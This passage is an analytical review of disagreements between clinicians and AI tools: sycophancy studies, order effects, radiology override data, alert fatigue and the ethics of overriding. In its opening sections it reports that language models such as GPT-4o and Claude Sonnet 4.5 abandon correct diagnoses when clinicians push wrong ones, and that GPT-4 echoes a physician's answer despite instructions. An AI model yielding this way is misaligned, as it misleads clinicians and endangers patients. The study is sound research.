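Most models switched to the wrong diagnosis less often when it was implausible, but GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of diagnoses that no expert would have considered. The effect of giving reasons varied between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct answer in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis, and in 16.5% when the clinician merely stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned correct answers less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician gave none (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may treat a bare statement as an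 authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

The simulated clinicians used short, well-written arguments based on the published case and general medical knowledge, and never supplied a new finding about the patient. The study therefore shows how models respond to contradiction, but not how well they use new information from the bedside.

### Who should give an opinion first

Clinicians' opinions influence models' answers, and models' answers influence clinicians, so it could matter which comes first. Everett and colleagues tested this after an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which physicians with access to a language model did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The model alone did better than the physicians who used it. One proposed explanation for these results was that the physicians lacked skill in prompting.

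Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to follow a set procedure. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it. The trial randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders. In one, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

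The 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases. Two physicians scored each answer without knowing its source, judging its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Physicians who answered before the model | 82% |
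| Model alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference in overall score between physicians who saw the model's analysis first and those who answered first could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that most affect care, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Seeing it first may have helped because the model was usually right, and the trial did not test what happens when it is wrong. When physicians who answered first then saw the analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

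The order also affected the model, although it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues compared its analyses with physicians' initial diagnoses in 58 conversations about two of the cases. The model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of conversations when the model answered first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer. The second opinion a physician received therefore often repeated part of her own, and she could easily have counted it as independent support.

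A physician and a model can still form their opinions separately. The physician can write down her diagnosis, ask the model about the case without revealing it, and then compare the answers. Software could enforce this by withholding her answer until the model has finished, which is safer than instructing the model to ignore it. For models that readily adopt a clinician's view, Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the model's list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. They warn that the clinician's view can still sway the model once the software combines the two opinions.

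Everett and colleagues credit the gain to their collaborative design, but it is less clear that the design succeeded where the earlier trial had failed. They used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but had no group using an ordinary chatbot. Only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from the initial answers of the physicians who worked through the case before the model, so some of their later gain may come from taking a second look.

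### How clinicians filter suggestions

Physicians in these trials followed a procedure, but clinicians left to themselves tend to use an assistant as a quick reference. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 American clinicians thought aloud while working through two complex cases based on real transplant patients. In 86% of encounters, they used the model to look up facts such as doses or contraindications. They usually gave it plenty of detail about the patient, but in 70% of encounters they only scanned the reply.

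One clinician had settled on an antibiotic plan before asking the model about a dose. The reply also included reasoning and alternative treatments, but the clinician stopped reading after finding the dose. The same clinician said that in another reply they only needed to read "the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". A clinician who reads this way can miss a disagreement, such as a different drug proposed two paragraphs further down, and come away thinking that the model supported the plan.

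Five of the 12 clinicians had to write a note to a specialist before using it as their question to the model. They read the replies more critically, checking whether the model had understood the main problem and objecting to the order of its steps. About 40% of all encounters included at least one follow-up question. The clinicians also disliked probabilities, and one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." This makes it harder to have clinicians combine their own estimate with the model's, because the calculation needs a number. The study had only 12 participants, mostly young, so its percentages describe this group and not clinicians in general.

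Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, looked at which suggestions physicians accept. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per patient. They then read a single written recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which they could not question, and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference, rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved for 51 plans and worsened for 6.

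The physicians relied on the advice more in cases they knew less about. They left their plans unchanged for 22.1% of patients typical of a primary care clinic, but for only 7.5% of patients who needed a specialist. On the specialist cases, adherence rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. Most changes were additions, such as a test, a treatment or a referral. The physicians did not accept all of the advice, and one rejected a suggestion to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. In 4.0% of cases, however, the revised plan included an inappropriate test or treatment that the original plan did not.

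The study's method may account for part of the gain. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from extra time. The researchers mostly work at Google, and Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the plans. The grader matched physicians' ratings for 178 of 200 plans written by AI, but nobody checked it in the same way on plans written by physicians. The grader also penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours a model that lists every test over a doctor who puts off a low-yield test until the next visit.

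Following a guideline does not always help the patient, and it can be wrong for someone with several illnesses. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial of an AI assistant in primary care that improved records and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

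## Overrides in hospital use and who proved right

In ordinary hospital work, often nobody finds out whether the clinician or the tool was right, whereas clinicians in an experiment know that someone will check their answers. One American hospital system kept both the clinician's and the tool's answers to a common question where mistakes are dangerous, whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung).

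### Radiologists and a tool that looks for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis studied a large academic health system that installed the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with a dye that turns the blood vessels white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps. The tool is a neural network trained on more than 15,000 such scans, and it gives a yes-or-no result. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the relevant slice and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

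The alert seldom worked as an early warning. In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived, so it reached her as a second opinion while she was reading. Nobody recorded whether she had already reached a conclusion.

The hospitals performed 62,915 of these scans after the tool arrived, and the researchers had the tool's answer for 53,880 of them.

| Radiologist | Tool | Share of scans | Approximate number |
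|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 8.9% | 4,810 |
| No clot | Clot | 1.7% | 940 |
| Clot | No clot | 1.6% | 850 |
| No clot | No clot | 87.8% | 47,290 |

The radiologists and the tool agreed on 96.7% of scans, but mostly because few scans show a clot. They would have agreed on 81% even if each had labeled the same number of scans positive but chosen them at random. Both called 8.9% of scans positive, and only one of them called another 3.3% positive, so they disagreed on about 27% of the scans that at least one of them called positive.

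The researchers also report that radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive answers and 97% of its negative ones, and infer that radiologists accept negative answers more readily. The counts give that inference little support, since disagreements were almost equally common in the two directions, about 940 and 850. The percentages differ because the tool gave eight times as many negative answers as positive ones. Two equally skilled radiologists working independently would produce a similar gap.

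### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues leave open whether the radiologists learned from their patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, or slipped into automation bias and checked its findings less carefully. Hospital incentives, such as the wish to avoid liability for a missed clot, could also have reduced rejections.

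A falling override rate can reflect either learning or a bias toward accepting the tool's advice. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans for clots, and 88 of the flags are correct. A radiologist who rejects 30 flags misses at least 18 clots, and if she later rejects only the 12 false flags, she has learned to judge them all correctly. But if only 70 of the flags are correct, the same drop from 30 rejections to 12 means she is now diagnosing at least 18 clots that don't exist, and those patients may take blood thinners for months without needing them. Missed clots are dangerous too, since more than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment.

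Under either explanation, radiologists should have diagnosed more clots as they accepted more flags. The tool flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18 flags in every 100 would add about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans. The average rate of diagnosis hardly changed after the tool arrived, from 10.1% to 10.3%. But monthly rates ranged from 7% to 14%, which could hide a 1.9-point rise between the first and second years. The group of radiologists also changed, and the vendor improved the display.

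Death rates don't settle the question either. The paper's abstract says that mortality did not change, but its table shows deaths within 30 days rising from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference more than five times its standard error. Deaths within a year barely changed. The rise is not good evidence against the tool, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%.

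### Differences between radiologists

The median radiologist rejected about 20% of positive findings in the first year and none by the fifth. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50%. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later returned to their own judgement.

Small numbers probably explain part of this spread. A radiologist who reads the median 5.4 scans a month sees only about seven flags a year, and one who gets four flags and rejects two has a rejection rate of 50%. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of seven over the whole period, most of them without a flag.

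Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's positive findings and male radiologists 18.0%. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 27 comparisons. Radiologists' experience and scan volume had no clear relation to how often they rejected findings. They rejected 18.5% of positive findings on the day shift and 15.4% at night, a difference that could also be due to chance.

The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the tool's preview image before signing the report. The researchers used this measure of engagement to divide 153 radiologists into four groups.

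| Share of alerts previewed | Positive findings rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked at the preview were bypassing the tool, while those who looked most were checking it and finding reasons to disagree. But preview use is a crude measure of engagement. A radiologist can study the full scan without using the preview, and one who already doubts a flag may open the preview to see what the tool reacted to, in which case the doubt causes the engagement.

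### Later scans of the disputed patients

Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues looked at 35,896 patients after their first scan with the tool to find out how disagreements ended. Only 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The table covers the patients about whom the clinicians and the tool disagreed, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages and test statistics.

| First scan | Patients scanned again | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist did | Neither did |
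|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 7 (15%) | 15 (31%) | 26 (54%) |
| Only the tool found a clot | 26 | 8 (31%) | 1 (4%) | 17 (65%) |

The evidence on who was right therefore comes from 74 patients. When the tool contradicted a radiologist's diagnosis of a clot, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot on more than half of the later scans. This is weak evidence that the tool was right, because patients with a diagnosed clot normally get blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the next scan. Among patients whose clot both had originally found and who had another scan, both found a clot again in only 36%, although most of the original diagnoses were presumably correct.

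A clear later scan is stronger evidence that there had been no clot when the radiologist had rejected the tool's flag, because those patients presumably got no blood thinners. The 17 clear scans are therefore fair evidence, though small clots can dissolve without treatment. In the eight patients with a clot on the later scan, the tool may have been right the first time, or a new clot may have formed in a patient already at high risk. The researchers plan to examine treatment in later work.

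They stress that radiologists sometimes stood by a diagnosis the tool had not made, while none of the tool's rejected findings was later reported by the tool alone. But a repeated finding is weak evidence of accuracy, because a radiologist can usually read the earlier report, and an anatomical feature that misled the first reader can mislead the next.

### Selective verification

The 74 patients may also differ from the other patients whose cases were disputed. When only some patients get the test that would settle a question, and doctors choose them for reasons related to the answer, a study that counts only those patients will give a distorted result. Statisticians call this verification bias.

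The study's figures imply that radiologists rejected a flag in about 500 of these first-time patients, 26 of whom had another scan. Suppose that 50 of 500 such patients really had a clot. Patients with a missed clot tend to stay breathless, so perhaps 20% of them come back for a scan, compared with 4% of the others. That brings back 10 patients with a clot and 18 without. A researcher who looked only at them would conclude that the tool had been right about 36% of the rejected flags, when the true share was 10%. In general, where *p* is the true share and *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the chances of a check for patients with and without the disease:

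share among those checked = *p* × *v*₁ / (*p* × *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *v*₀)

The two shares match only if *v*₁ and *v*₀ are equal. The distortion can also go the other way, for instance if patients with missed clots die or go to another hospital before anyone scans them again. Without assumptions about the patients who did not return, the tool could have been right about anywhere from 2% to 97% of the flags that radiologists rejected, even if every second scan was a perfect test of the first.

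Sepsis alerts have a worse version of the problem. When researchers define sepsis by orders for cultures and antibiotics, a doctor who dismisses an alert and orders neither makes it more likely that her decision will be counted as correct. Cases in which the clinician and the tool agree get the least checking. Nobody had a particular reason to recheck the 47,290 scans that both classified as clear, so any clots that both missed remain undetected.

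Researchers can correct for selective verification if they know why some patients had the test. In the example, each returning patient with a clot counts as five patients and each one without a clot counts as 25. This gives 50 patients with clots and 450 without, which matches the true rate of 10%. The correction fails if doctors chose patients partly for something they didn't record, such as how ill they looked. It is safer to have specialists reread a random sample of the disputed scans without knowing what the radiologist or the tool concluded. For lung clots, this also avoids the problem of treatment, because the original images don't change.

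### Medication alerts

Hospitals have recorded overrides of drug warnings for much longer than overrides of AI. Most of these warnings follow fixed rules, but studies of them show how researchers judge an override afterwards. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 46% to 96% of medication alerts were overridden, depending on the study. Such rates have raised doubts about the alerts and worries about patient safety. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how often prescribers were justified in overriding alerts and what reasons they gave.

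The volume of alerts explains many overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines. Inpatients' doctors got more than three alerts per medicine, and prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts. The researchers assessed 307 alerts and judged overrides inappropriate most often when the alert concerned a drug allergy, which can cause anything from hives to fatal shock. Prescribers who dismiss so many alerts may well dismiss warnings of real danger by habit.

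*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) in a Korean emergency department were clinically relevant. The study covered 20 medicines chosen because physicians often overrode their alerts, so the share is probably higher for other medicines. Physicians did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and at least 154 of those were irrelevant, so they were following many irrelevant alerts as well as overriding many.

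Deciding whether an override was appropriate also requires judgement. For *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher collected the relevant facts from the records for 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and a physician reviewed each case. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently. But both relied on the same records, so neither could credit a prescriber for something she knew about the patient but hadn't written down.

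### Sepsis alerts

The best-known field studies of sepsis alerts, published in 2022, examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts during 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed cases of sepsis. In response to clinicians' comments, the developers had set one hospital's version to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

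Staff responded very differently to the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes much of the contrast to clinicians' role in designing TREWS, though it notes that the two systems also differ in other ways. The accuracy of the alerts may matter as much. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives the Epic model a positive predictive value of 12% in an independent test. At that rate, staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, compared with fewer than three for TREWS.

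According to the same review, acting on a TREWS alert within three hours reduced deaths in hospital by 3.3 percentage points compared with leaving it unaddressed. "Reduced" is too strong, because quick responses weren't assigned at random. Clinicians may respond faster on a well-staffed ward, or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. An unaddressed alert isn't necessarily a disagreement, either, since the clinician may never have seen it. The 3.3 points are therefore a poor estimate of the harm done by wrong dismissals.

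Later work offers somewhat firmer evidence that alerts change what staff do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured real-world outcomes. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single Thai centre, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, versus about 60% in the usual-care group. Faster antibiotics help patients who have sepsis, but the figure leaves out patients given antibiotics because of a false alert.

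Some hospitals no longer wait for a clinician to accept an AI alert before acting on it. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. The automatic calls were associated with more team visits and fewer deaths among inpatients. A nurse can't stop the call by ignoring the alert, but the team can still decide at the bedside that the patient needs no intervention.

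*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, found that clinicians who distrusted these systems complained of frequent false alarms and of software that could not take into account what they saw at the bedside. Clinicians valued predictions most when the data were hard to interpret or when the alert recommended a specific action. But Adam Hart objected to just such a recommendation, so even a prompt that helps most of the time needs to be easy to refuse.

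### Tools that doctors stop opening

Overrides appear in the data only if the clinician looks at the tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial, published in Nature Medicine, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. One error in 100 is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

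Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. If a physician opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the rate would fall to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Physicians were more likely to use it when consulting radiology.

Yesil blames fatigue for the overall decline, but hours on shift reset every day, so they cannot explain a four-week decline unless shifts got longer. Physicians may have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or decided that the tool didn't save them time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers of what is very probably the same system, at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, had claimed larger time savings of an hour in admitting patients and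 25 minutes in the wait for a specialist, according to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*.

The SHAKED result differs from the lung clot study, where rejections were no more common at night. The lung clot software automatically shows every radiologist its answer, whereas physicians have to open SHAKED. Time pressure may therefore have more effect on whether clinicians consult an optional tool than on whether they agree with its answer. The comparison is loose because a radiologist working at night may have just started her shift.

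Clinicians may have no use for a prediction even when it is accurate. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, describes the MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center, which randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without a machine-learning risk score. The score had an AUROC of 0.84, but physicians saw it after making a treatment plan and changed the plan for only 1 of the 644 patients in the score group. The trial doesn't show how many of them disagreed with the score, since a physician can accept that a patient is at high risk and already be doing everything she thinks would help.

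### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues propose that developers train tools on overrides instead of treating them as failures. They borrow from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers from a language model and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. An override similarly pairs the tool's recommendation with the different action an expert chose for a real patient, and the hospital can later see how the patient fared. The researchers, who work at a company called Altitude, developed the idea while running a decision support system for patients with chronic diseases.

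The main example is SGLT2 inhibitors, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission in heart failure by about 26%. A clinician could decline to start one for any of five kinds of reason, and each calls for a different change to the system.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developers should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she isn't taking her medicines, which the chart omits | The information the tool receives |
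| Judgement | An experienced doctor sees that the patient's potassium is too high | How the tool ranks treatments |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing; leave the case out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The tool's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support offered |

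The last row is the proposal's most useful contribution. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline the drug because they are unsure how to start it, a system that simply counted overrides would stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They avoid it by giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area:

probability that the clinician prefers her own action = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × *D*))

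Here *D* is how much better the clinician's action is than the tool's, and *β* rises with her skill. Suppose *β* is 2.5 for an expert and 0.5 for a beginner, and each one's action is either one unit better or one unit worse than the tool's. The expert will prefer her own action 92% of the time if it is better and 8% of the time if it is worse, so her override has a likelihood ratio of about 12. For the beginner, the figures are 62% and 38%, and the ratio is only 1.6.

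The formula treats less skilled clinicians as less consistent, but it does not account for clinicians who are consistently wrong. As long as *β* is positive, every override counts at least slightly in favour of what the clinician did. The inappropriate overrides of allergy alerts in the Saudi hospitals would therefore lead a system to show fewer allergy alerts, unless the patients' outcomes corrected it. Outcomes are unreliable for this because hospitals observe them selectively. Even in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, where physicians saw every patient's outcome, they still believed in meaningless labels.

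Overrides caused by workload are also hard to filter out. Singh and colleagues would discard workflow overrides, but they acknowledge that clinicians don't label their reasons, so software must infer them from patterns. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason, and a busy prescriber may pick whichever reason is quickest to select. Hours on shift could help identify alerts that staff ignored because they were busy, but a tired doctor's override can still be correct.

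Acceptances can be as misleading as overrides when used as feedback for a system. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and they give her agreement little weight. In the lung clot study, the median radiologist eventually rejected none of the tool's positive findings. If that was automation bias, the signed reports would record the tool's false alarms as real clots. Retraining the tool on those reports would reinforce its errors, and it would then look more accurate when tested against later reports.

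Another difficulty is that the system defines the value of an action partly by how the clinic is paid. Singh and colleagues argue that contracts that reward good outcomes align payment with the patient's interest. Where contracts don't do this, the same method could teach a tool to recommend whatever suits the clinic's finances. The researchers are still testing the framework's predictions.

Overrides are better used to choose which cases to examine than treated as correct answers. In the lung clot study, the radiologists and the tool disagreed on about 1,800 of 53,880 scans. A panel could reread a random sample of those, along with some scans on which both agreed, and developers could train the tool on the panel's answers. If the sample included scans from each year, the panel could also find out whether the radiologists who stopped rejecting the tool's findings had learned when to trust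 it.

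## Rules for settling a disagreement

A doctor who disagrees with an AI tool usually has to act before anyone can find out who is right. Philosophers, professional bodies and engineers have proposed rules for this situation. The doctor could follow the tool, rely on a right to override it, or call in another physician, or the hospital could decide in advance which cases go to whom. Breast-screening programmes routinely use some of these rules, so trials have tested how they perform.

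In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test the first three rules on a case they invented with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the stomach or bowel before. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Untreated lung clots can kill, but studies suggest that clots this small don't always need treatment. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, especially in someone with this history, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

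The hospital has used a tool called PE-TER for more than five years, and the tool's treatment advice is about as good as that of the hospital's clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a stable patient who is afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no drug and watch the patient closely.

### Deferring to the tool

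If a tool is right more often than doctors are, a doctor who follows her own judgement whenever they disagree will usually do worse than one who follows the tool. *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2021) argues that practitioners are obliged to follow a superior tool because they should base their beliefs on the best available source. *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) considers a dermatologist and a tool that classify the same patch of skin differently and are equally confident. It says that deferring to the tool would seem reasonable because developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

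Some of the experiments in earlier sections support deferring to the tool, because physicians would have made fewer mistakes if they had always followed the dermatology assistant CORA or the endoscopy tool. But the researchers had put nearly all the relevant evidence on the page or in the video, so the physicians were unlikely to have information that the tool lacked. The emergency physicians who assessed bleeding patients did have such information.

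Bjerring and Busch are uneasy about their own conclusion because they think that deferring to a tool whose reasoning the doctor can't follow violates central principles of patient-centred medicine. Such a doctor will struggle to explain the options to her patient or to fit the decision to what the patient wants. They also accept that a doctor's practical know-how can sometimes excuse her for departing from the tool's advice. Pozzi and colleagues object to the word "excuse" because it implies that the tool's verdict is the standard and that the clinician has to justify any departure.

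In the lung clot case, deferring to PE-TER means giving a full dose of blood thinners. But Bjerring and Busch's argument for deferring applies only if the tool is better than the clinicians, and PE-TER is only about as good. If two sources are equally reliable, their reliability gives no reason to favor either one. Grote and Berens's reason for deferring doesn't help much either, because several experts' opinions on similar patients reveal little about this patient's fear of bleeding. The patient can also refuse the drug, whatever Dr Parker thinks of PE-TER.

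### Leaving the clinician out

If a clinician should always defer to a better tool, it is hard to see why she should be involved in the decision at all. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors drew that conclusion in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They think superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some of this work by 2030, and that keeping a human to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

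Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes three studies in which AI outperformed physicians or standard care. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

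These studies compare AI with doctors, but the essay's most striking claim is that adding a doctor makes AI worse. It bases this mainly on the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments and the review of 52 clinical studies, in which human-AI pairs usually failed to beat the better of the two working alone. Results from individual experiments are mixed. In one that used 302 published cases, a Google model listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 59.1% of cases alone and in 51.7% when internists used it. In a randomised trial of treatment decisions, 92 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so adding physicians made little difference.

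The essay gives two reasons why a doctor might make the results worse. People often distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, an effect found in about three quarters of the studies on this. Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have observed in endoscopists who worked with AI during colonoscopies. Neither effect is inevitable. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had useful information to add to the tool's estimates, though the gain disappeared when they combined the two themselves.

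Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler defended the essay in a reply that the physician Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 visits to the virtual urgent care service that Cedars-Sinai runs with K Health. The tool questioned each patient in an online chat and proposed a treatment, and a physician with access to the proposal then made the final recommendation. Reviewers rated the tool's proposals as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' recommendations in 67%. The study used real patients rather than tidy case summaries, which answers a common objection. But K Health, which makes the tool, paid for the study, and the researchers could not establish whether the physicians had read the tool's proposals. Any physicians who hadn't read them were working without the tool, so their recommendations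 can't show that physicians make its proposals worse.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better. Two of its authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He also pointed out that many of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. In the same week, the association and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework which holds that physicians' tasks will change but their lasting duties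 will not. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit the patient's goals among those duties.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Whyte's point about simulations is relevant to the essay's claim, but his claim about what medicine is does not show that a doctor improves a diagnosis. The essay does little to address patients who would make different choices given the same facts. Wachter agrees that doctors sometimes get in the way when the facts have been assembled, but he thinks the essay undervalues what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the physicians Parsons and Rodman make a similar distinction. They accept that AI may match or surpass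 doctors at diagnosis, but they want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome.

The essay's argument applies where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, so it doesn't apply to Dr Parker's case. Even if PE-TER were better at predicting clots and bleeds, someone would still have to ask the patient which of the two they consider worse.

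### A right to override

Most official guidance gives the clinician the final decision. The 2018 Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, requires a human to make the final decision when it affects a person's life or quality of life, if time and circumstances permit. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance asks that clinicians be able to override AI decisions, and European Union law has a similar provision for high-risk systems. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI may assist with decisions but never make them autonomously.

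One argument for giving the clinician the final say is that she has to answer to the patient for what happens, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a decision she had no power to change. Another is that she may notice things the tool has no data on, such as a dialysis catheter. A hospital can also apply this rule on the first day it uses a tool, because it doesn't need to estimate whether the clinician or the tool is more accurate.

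Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidance doesn't tell clinicians when to overrule the AI. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care, recommends mechanisms to overrule predictions "when necessary" but leaves the user to decide what counts as necessary. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still follow the guideline. Pozzi and colleagues take their example of a harmful override from outside medicine. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park in England overruled a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster, and the crash seriously injured five people. They note that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed when someone overruled a correct AI tool.

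They are less convincing when they suggest that the rule forces an all-or-nothing choice. A clinician with the right to override may follow the tool, reject it or choose something in between, and the quoted guidelines all allow this. Dr Parker, for example, might reconsider after seeing PE-TER's advice and settle on a short course of blood thinners. The rule's weakness is instead that it doesn't help her choose.

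A more practical criticism is that clinicians can't properly exercise the right to disagree. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be wrong. Following the tool is often easier, so her formal right to disagree doesn't give her an even choice.

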